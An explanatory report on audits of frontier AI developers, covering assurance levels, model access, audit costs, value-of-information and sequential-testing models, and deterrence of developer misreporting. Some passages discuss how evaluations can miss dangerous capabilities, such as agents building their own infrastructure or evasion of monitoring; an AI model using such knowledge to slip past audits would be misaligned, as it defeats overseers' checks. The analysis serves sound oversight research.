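# Costly audits of frontier AI developers: when to gather evidence and when inspection is not worth its cost

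## What auditors of AI developers check and why checking is costly

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of such a developer as third-party checking of its safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. By that definition, reading a developer's published safety report or testing a product that any customer can buy is not an audit.

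An audit consists of one or more inspections. An inspection is a single act of checking a claim, such as re-running a test or reading the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Each inspection costs money, takes time or exposes confidential information, so someone has to decide which claims to inspect and how often, and which to take on trust.

### Developer, regulator and auditor

*Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes the standard roles in this kind of work. A responsible party answers for the subject matter, users rely on it, and a practitioner examines it. For AI, the developer is the responsible party, the regulator is the most important user, and the auditor is the practitioner.

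The developer wants to release its models on time and keep its methods secret. It knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it left out of the published report. Brundage and colleagues recommend outside audits partly because developers cannot fully anticipate the risks of their own systems, and partly because they face commercial pressure to release them. An unsafe developer may therefore be hiding a problem, or may sincerely believe that there is none.

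The regulator is the public body that decides whether the developer may proceed. It can let an unsafe developer proceed (a wrongful approval) or stop a safe one (a wrongful block). Before it sees new evidence, it has only a prior, the probability it assigns to the developer being unsafe. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to this role. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. No public body has this role in the United States. Six companies there have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But their accord is voluntary and, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*,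 puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and does not specify what the auditors must test.

The auditor may be the regulator's own staff or an outside body, and it sees only what the developer and regulator let it see. Its interests depend a good deal on who hires it. Brundage and colleagues warn that even when an auditor's fee does not depend on its findings, the auditor may expect future work or continued access to depend on them. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, verification was expensive, and the risks were uncertain or fell on third parties. The researchers therefore argue that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave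 much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. They did not measure how well public and private auditors performed.

### What an auditor can ask to see

The cheapest evidence is the developer's own test results. A developer can also supply a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such harm, and the evidence includes test reports and the findings of outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope covers how users reach the model and allows for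 a year of improvement in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new case.

Reviewers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and practitioners mostly think well of them, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics say they create false assurance. A safety case is mainly useful to an auditor as a guide to which claims matter most to the developer's argument.

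Auditors also check the model itself. With black-box access, the auditor sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's internals, including its activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output), and retrain the model without restriction. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further on the auditor's own data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests.

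Auditors have reason to go beyond querying a model because nobody can try every input. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that results from sampling alone depend heavily on the auditor's skill at drawing out a capability, and that further training can expose behaviour that ordinary queries miss. Auditors may also want a version of the model without its safety training, since a refusal to answer can look like an inability to answer. The labels for levels of access are not used consistently. Charnock and colleagues class next-word probabilities as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues include nearly the same data in the package they call black-box.

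Training records help an auditor check whether the company has other important models besides the one being audited. Compute accounting, for instance, compares the computing power a company had with the uses it declares, and a large unexplained remainder could be an undisclosed training run. Internal documents (incident reports, release checklists, board minutes) show what the company decided, and staff interviews help to show whether people follow the written policy. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because models and methods of attack keep changing, and that findings about governance do so most slowly. They also rate model audits as more expensive and more disruptive to releases than governance audits.

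### Error, selection and fabrication

IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud in financial audits, distinguishes fraud from error only by intent. The distinction matters because procedures that detect error may not detect fraud. Fraud by senior management is the hardest to find because managers can alter the records and override the controls.

An honest error, such as scoring a test with a faulty script, can be found by having somebody else repeat the scoring. Repeating the scoring does not expose selective reporting, because every reported number is true. A developer might run a test many times and publish only the most reassuring run, or publish only results with the safeguards switched on, which make the model look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way round them. To catch this, the auditor needs a complete list of what the developer ran.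 Fabrication means false evidence, such as invented results, edited logs, or a safer model handed over for testing than the one customers get. Even a complete set of company records is not enough to catch fabrication, so the auditor needs evidence from a source the developer does not control.

"Misreport" covers both selective reporting and fabrication. An auditor can often show that a report is misleading without showing that anyone intended to mislead, and IAASB leaves the legal question of whether fraud occurred to others.

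### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. An auditor at a low level accepts many of the company's statements without checking them, and checks more of them directly at each higher level.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access | What auditors should catch | What they could still miss |
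|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box queries to several versions of a model; some internal information; written statements by the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
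| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced visits by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

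The detection columns are judgements about a design, and nobody has yet carried out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They also attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost figures.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice and auditors can do it now. Its weakness is that it relies on the company's word. Their near-term goal for the leading developers, for example those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art, is AAL-2. At that level, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gathered themselves, examine the company as well as the model, and confirm that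 the model they tested is the one the company deployed. Beyond this, Brundage and colleagues decline to say which developers should face which level, and treat the choice as a trade-off between the cost of the audit and the consequences of a mistaken conclusion.

The recommendation has a gap because an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, yet the companies nearest the frontier plausibly have the most to gain from misreporting. The auditor may well notice a cherry-picked result in an area it samples, but it would probably miss deception that a developer had planned around the sample.

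### What checking costs

Fees are the most visible cost of an audit, but a public auditor also needs staff with skills that few people have. The EU was adding 38 staff to its AI Office in the summer of 2026, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), whereas Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that auditing in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US could take hundreds. The developer's staff also spend time supervising access and answering questions. Tests and re-runs use computing power, and Brundage and colleagues expect that rising stakes may increase this spending enough to cancel the savings from automation.

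Audits also take time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most outside model evaluations, and waiting that long may delay a developer's release. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer may keep changing the model during those weeks, leaving the auditor with findings about a version nobody deploys.

Giving auditors access can also expose a developer's secrets. An outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture from its next-word probabilities alone, and deeper access makes it easier to reconstruct more. An auditor with several clients may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that secure facilities, limited accounts and confidentiality agreements can contain most of this, though somebody has to build and staff those protections. Protecting personal data can also make an audit less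 accurate. *Differential privacy* protects individuals by adding random noise to the statistics an auditor receives. The auditor has to divide a limited privacy budget among those statistics, so some are noisier than others. In the model of *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), a developer that knows which harms the auditor measures poorly can shift its effort away from reducing them.

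The last cost, which audit budgets leave out, comes from false alarms. Every test has a false alarm rate, the probability that inspectors report a problem at a safe developer. A regulator that acts on a false alarm blocks a safe product, so the developer loses revenue and its customers lose the product's benefits. Giving inspectors more access and time can lower this rate, so spending less on an inspection may only shift the expense to the developer and its customers, where it is harder to see.

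### Two reasons to inspect

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backward from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it when people act in their own interest and know things the rule-maker does not. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Mechanism design theory* describes it as a search for "the best rules of the game". In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the regulator designs the rules and the model providers hold the private information.

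For example, a taxpayer knows what she earned, but the tax office knows only what she and others report. Americans report wages, which their employers also report, with 99 percent accuracy, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. For income with little or no outside reporting, the misreporting rate is about 55 percent. Outside reporting may not explain the whole gap, since employers also withhold tax from wages and the self-employed differ from employees in other ways. A developer reporting on its own safety tests seems more like a taxpayer whose income gets little outside reporting.

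Suppose a builder can save $1,000 in tax by leaving a job off her return. An audit would always find the omission, and she would then owe the $1,000 plus a $4,000 fine. If the tax office audits a share *p* of returns, hiding the job gains her an average of 1,000(1 − *p*) − 4,000*p* = 1,000 − 5,000*p* dollars. When *p* is above one in five, she loses money on average by hiding the job, so a self-interested builder declares it.

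Once the threat of an audit leads everyone to pay their taxes, tax auditors find nothing year after year, but their budget is still well spent because the tax comes in. Audits of AI developers can likewise be useful either for changing developers' behaviour or for informing a regulator's decision. An inspection meant to inform a decision is worth its cost only if some possible result would change what the regulator does. A regulator that would approve the model whatever the auditor found should save the fee. The case for this kind of inspection is stronger when the regulator is unsure what to decide and the test is accurate.

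An inspection can also be worthwhile because it deters lying, which depends on how likely the developer thinks an inspection is. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the rule-maker sets an audit probability for each possible report, along with penalties for misreporting, so that telling the truth is the agent's best choice. Deterrence is a reason to inspect the reports a liar would most want to file, even when they come from a company the regulator already trusts. For an AI developer, these are usually reports of no problems.

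Deterrence cannot correct a developer's sincere misjudgement of its own model, because the developer will truthfully report what it believes whatever the penalty. Only an inspection that reveals new information about the model can correct the error. The tax example hides this limit because the builder knows what she earned. Deterrence also needs commitment, which is the regulator's ability to bind itself to an inspection rule. Without it, once the threat of inspection has made every report honest, the regulator has a strong incentive to skip the inspection and save the money.

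## Decision models of when honest evidence is worth buying

We assume for now that the developer hides nothing, so an inspection can mislead only by chance. The regulator can decide at once or pay for evidence first. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) score each choice by its opportunity loss, meaning how much worse it turns out than the choice the decision maker would have made knowing the truth. A correct decision has no opportunity loss, so the regulator only has to estimate the losses from wrongful approval and wrongful blocking.

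The value of information is the expected loss of the best decision without the evidence, minus the expected loss of the best decision with it. Subtracting the price of the evidence gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. If the net gain is negative, the regulator should decide without the evidence.

### The value of one inspection

Let *p* be the prior probability that the developer is unsafe, *A* the loss from a wrongful approval, *B* the loss from a wrongful block, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Without evidence, the expected loss is *pA* from approving and (1 − *p*)*B* from blocking, and the regulator chooses the option with the smaller loss. A regulator that inspects, blocks after an alarm and approves after a clean result will approve the unsafe developers that the inspection misses and block the safe ones that set off a false alarm.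 Its expected loss from these mistakes is *p*(1 − *d*)*A* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the prior probability of a problem is 0.1, wrongful approval loses 100 and wrongful blocking loses 10. A test has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. Without the test, approving has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and blocking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the regulator blocks. If it acts on the test instead, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 from missed problems and 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 from false alarms. The total is 2.9, so the test is worth up to 9 − 2.9 = 6.1.

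A perfect test would cut the loss from 9 to zero, so no audit of this developer is worth more than 9. Ronald Howard set the same ceiling in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He imagined a clairvoyant who sells the truth, and treated the clairvoyant's fair price as an upper bound on the value of any real experiment. The bound is useful because the regulator can calculate it before anyone estimates the audit's accuracy.

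### When no result would change the decision

An alarm from the inspection multiplies the odds that the developer is unsafe by *d*/*f*, which is 8 in the example, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is 2/9. The regulator should approve when the odds are below *B*/*A*, which is 1 to 10 in the example, or a probability of about 0.09.

The test is worthless when the regulator would make the same decision whatever the result. This happens when the prior is below about 0.012, where even an alarm leaves the odds under 1 to 10 and the regulator approves, or above about 0.31, where even a clean result leaves the odds over 1 to 10 and the regulator blocks. Between those limits, the test's value rises to a peak of about 6.4 at the prior where the regulator is indifferent between approving and blocking, and then falls.

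| Prior | Best choice without evidence | Expected loss without evidence | Expected loss when acting on the test | Value of the test | Worth buying at a price of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Approve | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0 | No |
| 0.03 | Approve | 3.0 | 1.57 | 1.43 | No |
| 0.05 | Approve | 5.0 | 1.95 | 3.05 | Just |
| 0.10 | Block | 9.0 | 2.90 | 6.10 | Yes |
| 0.20 | Block | 8.0 | 4.80 | 3.20 | Just |
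| 0.30 | Block | 7.0 | 6.70 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.40 | Block | 6.0 | 8.60 | 0 | No |

In the first and last rows, obeying the test would do more harm than ignoring it, so its value is zero. At a price of 3, the test pays only for priors between about 0.05 and 0.21. A regulator that spends its whole inspection budget on the developers it distrusts most may therefore be buying evidence about companies it was going to block in any case. (Deterrence can justify inspecting outside this range, but these models leave it out.)

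Whether evidence is worth gathering depends partly on its price. According to a basic theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions*, if waiting for a result is free and the result might change the decision, waiting is always better on average.

### Buying evidence in steps

A regulator can buy an audit in stages. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) gives a rule for collecting cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose. According to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, the problem came from Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, who encountered it as wartime analysts at Columbia University.

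In an audit, the regulator using this rule updates the odds after each test, multiplying them by 8 after an alarm and by 2/9 after a clean result. It blocks if the odds rise above an upper limit, approves if they fall below a lower one, and otherwise orders another test. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that this procedure needs the fewest observations on average of any with the same error rates. Most of the reduction comes from easy cases, which end early.

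In Wald's test, the investigator chooses the tolerable error rates, which determine the limits for stopping. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead derive the stopping rule from the losses from wrong decisions and the cost of sampling. They give explicit solutions for two actions and a constant cost per observation. Under this rule, a regulator stops gathering evidence when further evidence costs more than it is expected to save.

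If each test costs 3, the regulator in the example stops after one. A clean result lowers the probability that the developer is unsafe to 2.4 percent, so approving loses 2.4 on average, which is less than the cost of a second test. An alarm raises the probability to 47 percent, and the regulator blocks.

At a price of 1 per test, the regulator should keep testing after the alarm, even though a single retest is worth nothing on its own. One clean result would not bring the odds back under 1 to 10, but two in a row would. Approving only after two clean retests cuts the regulator's expected loss from 5.3 to 2.9, a saving of 2.4. The retests cost about 1.6 on average, because the regulator buys the second only if the first comes back clean. The value of a test therefore depends on the tests that could follow it, and a regulator that looks only one test ahead will sometimes stop too soon.

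The multiplication assumes that the tests err independently. If the first test missed a dangerous capability because nobody wrote a good prompt for it, running the same prompts again will probably miss it too, so the second result deserves much less weight than the formula implies. A second test by a different team using different methods comes closer to being independent.

### What a clean record proves

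Often the evidence is a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 2,995 trials. Certifying a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the target failure rate gives approximately the same number. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials.

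For rare disasters, the amount of observation needed soon becomes impractical. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues aims for a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. Showing that from a clean record alone would take about 30 million system-years of observation.

The sample size also determines the detection rate. If "unsafe" means failing once in 1,000 trials, an inspection of 100 trials finds the problem less than 10 percent of the time, and a detection rate of 0.8 takes about 1,600 trials. The number of trials worth running depends on the cost of each, which the customary 95 percent standard does not take into account. The following results use the prior and losses of the main example and assume that a safe model never fails, so one failure proves a model unsafe. At 0.001 per trial, the regulator should continue until it has seen about 2,400 trials without a failure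 and then approve. At 0.01 per trial, no number of trials is worth its cost, and the regulator should block without testing.

The probability that a model is safe, given a clean record, depends on the prior, so 95 percent confidence does not mean a 95 percent probability of safety. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare three priors: one that treats every failure rate as equally likely, one that puts most of its weight near "never fails" and "always fails", and one that puts 98 percent of its weight exactly on those two extremes. If a sample contains plenty of both failures and successes, all three priors lead to nearly the same estimate. But after 3,000 trials with no failures, Raiffa and Schlaifer's formulas give expected failure rates of about 1 in 3,000, 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 225 million, respectively. The clean record that a developer most wants to present is therefore the kind that does least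 to settle a disagreement between people who started with different priors.

### Risks that build up over several steps

Some dangerous tasks, such as setting up its own infrastructure, would require an AI agent to pass a series of milestones. Testers often prepare a starting state at each milestone, run the agent from there a few times and record whether it passes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record of only failures proves about an agent that can make many attempts after release.

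The answer depends mostly on whether a failed attempt wipes out earlier progress. Suppose an agent must pass *k* milestones and has *N* attempts, each at a single milestone and with a small chance *q* of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs *k* successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about *Nq*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it keeps what it has achieved, the *k* successes can come at any time, and the chance is about (*Nq*)<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!.

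Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published record in which two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5 percent confidence, forty failures are compatible with a pass rate of about 8.8 percent at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is about 1 in 16,600. If failures reset the agent's progress, the record shows that the chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a tighter computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. The gap grows with the number of attempts. Certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 clean results with full resets and about 16 million without resets.

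An agent that saves files and resumes work the next day looks more like the second case, so an auditor should find out what survives a failure before deciding how many tests to buy. The tests should also go mainly to stretches the agent would rarely complete within its allowed attempts. Under the model, stretches it would almost certainly complete eventually need almost no tests.

All these figures depend on the assumption that, whatever has happened so far in an attempt, the agent is no more likely to pass the next milestone in use than it was from the prepared states. The audit does not test this assumption, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone estimates understated how often agents completed the whole task. Successes at different milestones may also share a hidden cause. If one trick works at every milestone, an agent that knows it will pass them all,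 and multiplying the small probabilities together will badly understate the risk.

### Evidence that is useful only in combination

One way to spend an audit budget is to repeatedly buy the item with the most value for its price. This works well when each new item adds less than the one before. It can work poorly when two pieces of evidence are complements, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The two retests after an alarm were an extreme case, worth nothing individually and 2.4 together.

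Howard's bidding example in Howard and Matheson is a milder case. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Learning its costs would raise its expected profit by 1/96, learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, and learning both would raise it by 29/96. The combined gain is slightly more than the sum because only a company that knows both figures can be sure never to win a contract at a loss.

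In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) find the same difficulty in audits of AI reviewers. A team has a batch of answers drafted by one model and must decide whether to release the drafts or a reviewer's revised answers. It can buy individual reviews and verified correct answers, and it stops once no unseen evidence could overturn its choice. Suppose the draft answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question and the reviewer would answer "no". Buying the review alone does not reduce the largest lead the reviewer might gain on that question, because "no" might be right. If the team already knows that "yes" is right, buying the review reduces that lead by one answer. A team that ranks single purchases by their immediate value would value this review at zero and might never buy it.

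Their remedy is to value all the evidence on one question as a bundle. Given the complete record, a fast algorithm can then find a sufficient set of evidence that costs at most a fixed multiple of the cheapest one. This multiple grows slowly with the number of options and is about 2.5 for four options. A real auditor does not have the complete record, and Bui and Mai construct cases with *n* open questions where one purchase would settle the matter, but any reliable search needs (*n* + 1)/2 purchases on average in the worst case, or 50 purchases for 99 open questions.

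The order in which evidence is bought also affects the expected cost. If a review costs 1, a verified answer costs 4 and the reviewer agrees with the draft three times in four, buying the review first costs 2 on average for a single question, because the verified answer is needed only when the reviewer disagrees. Buying the verified answer first always costs 4.

Bui and Mai's guarantee covers only which option is better. In one of their studies, rechecking five of 48 reports on electricity demand was enough to prove that two procedures were equally accurate, but both were right on only eight of the 48. A regulator needs to know whether a developer is safe enough, and evidence that is enough to rank two options may be of very little help in judging that.

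The lesson about bundles applies more directly. In compute accounting, for example, an auditor learns little about hidden training runs from a company's total computing power alone or from its list of declared uses alone. An auditor who evaluates the two requests separately could therefore reject both.

### When the prior and the losses are guesses

Decision models of inspection need the probability that a frontier developer is unsafe and the size of the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and nobody knows either. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept that such judgements may rest on thin evidence, but they think the decision maker must still make them. When each round of sampling has a substantial fixed cost, the choice whether to sample at all depends critically on the prior, and they call choosing one "a vital and unavoidable responsibility of the decision maker". A regulator that declines to state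 a prior must still decide whether to inspect, and either way it acts as if it had one.

The guesses also matter less than the objection implies, as long as they are not wildly wrong. Whether the test can change the decision depends on one ratio, the expected loss from approving divided by the expected loss from blocking. With the example's error rates, the test can change the decision when this ratio is between 1/8 and 4.5. Before the test, the ratio is 10/9. The example assumes a loss of 100 from wrongful approval, but the true loss could be anywhere from about 11 to 405 and the test would still have some value.

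Suppose the loss from a wrongful approval is ten times the estimate, 1,000 instead of 100. Approving without evidence then loses 100 on average, and blocking still loses 9. Acting on the test loses 20.9, because it misses one unsafe developer in five and each miss now loses 1,000. The regulator should therefore block whatever the result, so the value of the test falls from 6.1 to zero.

For a developer the regulator already trusts, however, higher stakes make the test more valuable. At a prior of 0.01, the test was worthless when wrongful approval cost 100, but it is worth about 6.9 when wrongful approval costs 1,000. At a price of 3, the range of priors in which the test is worth buying shifts from 0.05–0.21 to about 0.005–0.029. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to inspect companies with good reputations and to demand better tests for doubtful ones. At a prior of 0.1 and a loss of 1,000,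 a single test with the same false alarm rate would need a detection rate above 92 percent to have any value, and about 95 percent to justify a price of 3. Two independent tests of the original quality, with approval only if both are clean, would together be worth 3.3.

A regulator that refuses to name a prior can reason from the worst case instead. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, distinguishes rules that minimise average risk under some prior, called Bayes rules, from minimax rules, which minimise the largest risk. In the original example, approving can lose 100, acting on the test loses 20 on average if the developer is unsafe, and blocking can never lose more than 10. Minimax reasoning says to block and save the fee, and it says the same when the catastrophe is ten times worse. (Choosing by lottery between blocking outright and acting on a free test would lower the worst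 expected loss to about 6.9, but a regulator could hardly defend blocking a company by lottery.)

This is a poor general policy because it would block a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe as readily as one with an even chance, and no test with a detection rate of 0.8 would change the decision. Worst-case reasoning is more sensible when the regulator applies it only to priors it finds believable. If officials agree only that the prior lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the largest expected loss is 20 from approving, 9.5 from blocking, and 7.8 from testing, including the test's price of 3. They should buy the test, even if they cannot agree on the prior. If wrongful approval instead caused a loss of 1,000, the largest expected loss from testing would rise to 43.8, and they should block.

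## Models of auditing when developers can lie

In the models so far, the developer hides nothing. Costly state verification, a branch of contract theory, studies when to pay for a check on someone who may lie. In this setting, one party knows a fact, the other can learn it only at a cost, and they agree on the rules in advance.

### Checking only some reports

The term "costly state verification" comes from Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In one reading of the model, an investor finances a project whose return only the firm running it sees. The firm reports the return, and a check costs money but always reveals the true figure. If a fixed rule determines which reports are checked, the firm must pay the same amount after every unchecked report, because otherwise it would always choose the unchecked report with the lowest payment.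 Under Townsend's assumptions about risk and cost, the best contract requires a check only when the firm reports a low return. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the firm repays a fixed sum and the lender examines the books only if the firm says it cannot pay.

A regulator with a fixed inspection rule faces the same restriction. If one uninspected report led to full release and another led to release to a small group, every developer that wanted full release would file the first report.

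Townsend then considers random checks. In an example with two possible returns, a firm that falsely claims the low return loses everything if the investor checks. Checking every claim of a low return deters lying more than necessary, so the investor can check slightly less often without tempting the firm to lie. Random checks can therefore be better than fixed ones, and Townsend concedes that this limits the force of the results about fixed rules.

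Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, designed random audits for a tax collector. They assume that audits are always accurate, that taxpayers care only about their average outcome, and that nobody can pay more than they own. In their example, half the taxpayers own 1, a quarter own 2 and a quarter own 3, and an audit costs 1. The best scheme audits three-fifths of those who report 1, one-fifth of those who report 2 and nobody who reports 3.

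A taxpayer who reports owning 2 must pay all 2 in tax, and gets it all back if an audit confirms the report. The refund makes lying less attractive, because a taxpayer who owns 3 and reports 2 pays the same tax but never qualifies for the refund. The scheme raises 1.1 per taxpayer after audit costs, compared with 1.0 for the best scheme without randomness.

Border and Sobel add that honest taxpayers would still prefer to be audited if they disliked risk, the case Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png analysed in their 1989 work. But setting taxes and rebates at their extremes is then generally inefficient, because the uncertainty itself hurts honest taxpayers.

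*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a situation closer to that of an industrial regulator. A firm knows more about its costs than the regulator that sets its prices, and the regulator can pay to observe the firm's actual costs. In the best policy, the regulator audits after the firm reports high costs, and orders a refund to consumers if the actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. In an important special case, the regulator can set the price without considering the audit, but the decision to audit still depends on the price.

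A liar would most like to report low income or high costs, just as a dishonest AI developer would most like to report "safe".

### How often the regulator must inspect

The regulator in the earlier example has a prior of 0.1 and loses 100 from a wrongful approval and 10 from a wrongful block. Suppose an unsafe developer gains *G* by reporting "safe" and winning approval. If an inspection finds the problem, the developer forfeits *G* and pays a penalty *F* as well. The regulator inspects a "safe" report with audit probability *a*, and the detection rate is *d*, so a lie fails with probability *ad*. On average, lying brings the developer

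(1 − *ad*)*G* − *adF* = *G* − *ad*(*G* + *F*).

A developer that admits the problem gains nothing, so a self-interested one tells the truth when

*a* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

Suppose *G* is 20, *F* is 100, *d* is 0.8, and an inspection costs 3 and never raises a false alarm. The audit probability must then be at least 20/(0.8 × 120), or about 21 percent. If everyone is honest, nine developers in ten report "safe", so inspections cost 0.9 × 0.208 × 3, or about 0.56 per developer. The regulator makes no mistakes, because it blocks the developers that admit a problem and approves the others.

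Using the same test only for information would cost much more. Inspecting every developer would cost 3 and still miss one unsafe developer in five, which adds a loss of 2. The total is 5, compared with 9 for deciding without evidence.

The saving from deterrence disappears abruptly if the regulator inspects too little. At an audit probability of 20 percent, an unsafe developer still gains 0.8 on average by lying, so every unsafe developer lies. The regulator then loses 8.4 from wrongful approvals and spends 0.6 on inspections, which is no better than blocking every developer. A regulator that is unsure of *G* or *d* should therefore inspect more than the formula requires. Raising the audit probability by ten percentage points would cost only 0.27 per developer.

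Deterrence also changes which developers are worth inspecting. At a cost of 3, this test is worth running as a source of information only when the prior is between about 0.04 and 0.23. As a deterrent, it is worth running at any prior above about 0.006. There is no upper limit because the threat makes even a heavily distrusted developer report honestly, so the regulator can approve it when it is safe. The earlier warning against spending the inspection budget on distrusted companies therefore applies only where penalties are too weak to deter lying.

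In the example, no audit probability can deter lying if the penalty *F* is below 5. Even if the regulator inspects every report, one lie in five succeeds, so a liar expects to gain 0.2 × 20 = 4 and to pay 0.8*F*, which is less than 4. Every developer therefore reports "safe", the regulator learns nothing from the reports, and an inspection is worthwhile only if the information it provides justifies its cost.

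The calculation assumes that the regulator keeps its promise to inspect, even though the inspections find nothing. In Border and Sobel's scheme, the collector has another reason to skip audits, because it must pay a rebate to each honest taxpayer it audits. In their example the collectors are bandits, and the villagers they tax might never believe that the bandits would give anything back. Bandits who cannot make that promise credible do best with a scheme without randomness, which leaves them with 1.0 instead of 1.1 in the example. Border and Sobel suggest that the bandits could set up a bureaucracy whose officials have their own incentives to follow the rules.

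### Rare inspections with heavy penalties

The deterrence condition suggests that a regulator can inspect less often and deter just as well if it raises the penalty. Border and Sobel associate this argument with Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of crime. If checks are accurate, a large enough penalty makes enforcement almost free. Townsend reaches the same conclusion for a firm that regards ruin as infinitely bad. The investor can then make the chance of a check as close to zero as it likes, but not exactly zero.

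The table shows how the argument applies to the example. In the last two columns, inspections have a false alarm rate of 0.1 and the regulator treats every alarm as proof of a lie.

| Penalty | Lowest audit probability that deters | Inspection cost per developer | Chance of wrongly penalising a safe developer | Loss to that developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 2.70 | 10% | 25 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 1.69 | 6.3% | 40 |
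| 100 | 20.8% | 0.56 | 2.1% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.07 | 0.25% | 1,020 |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.007 | 0.025% | 10,020 |

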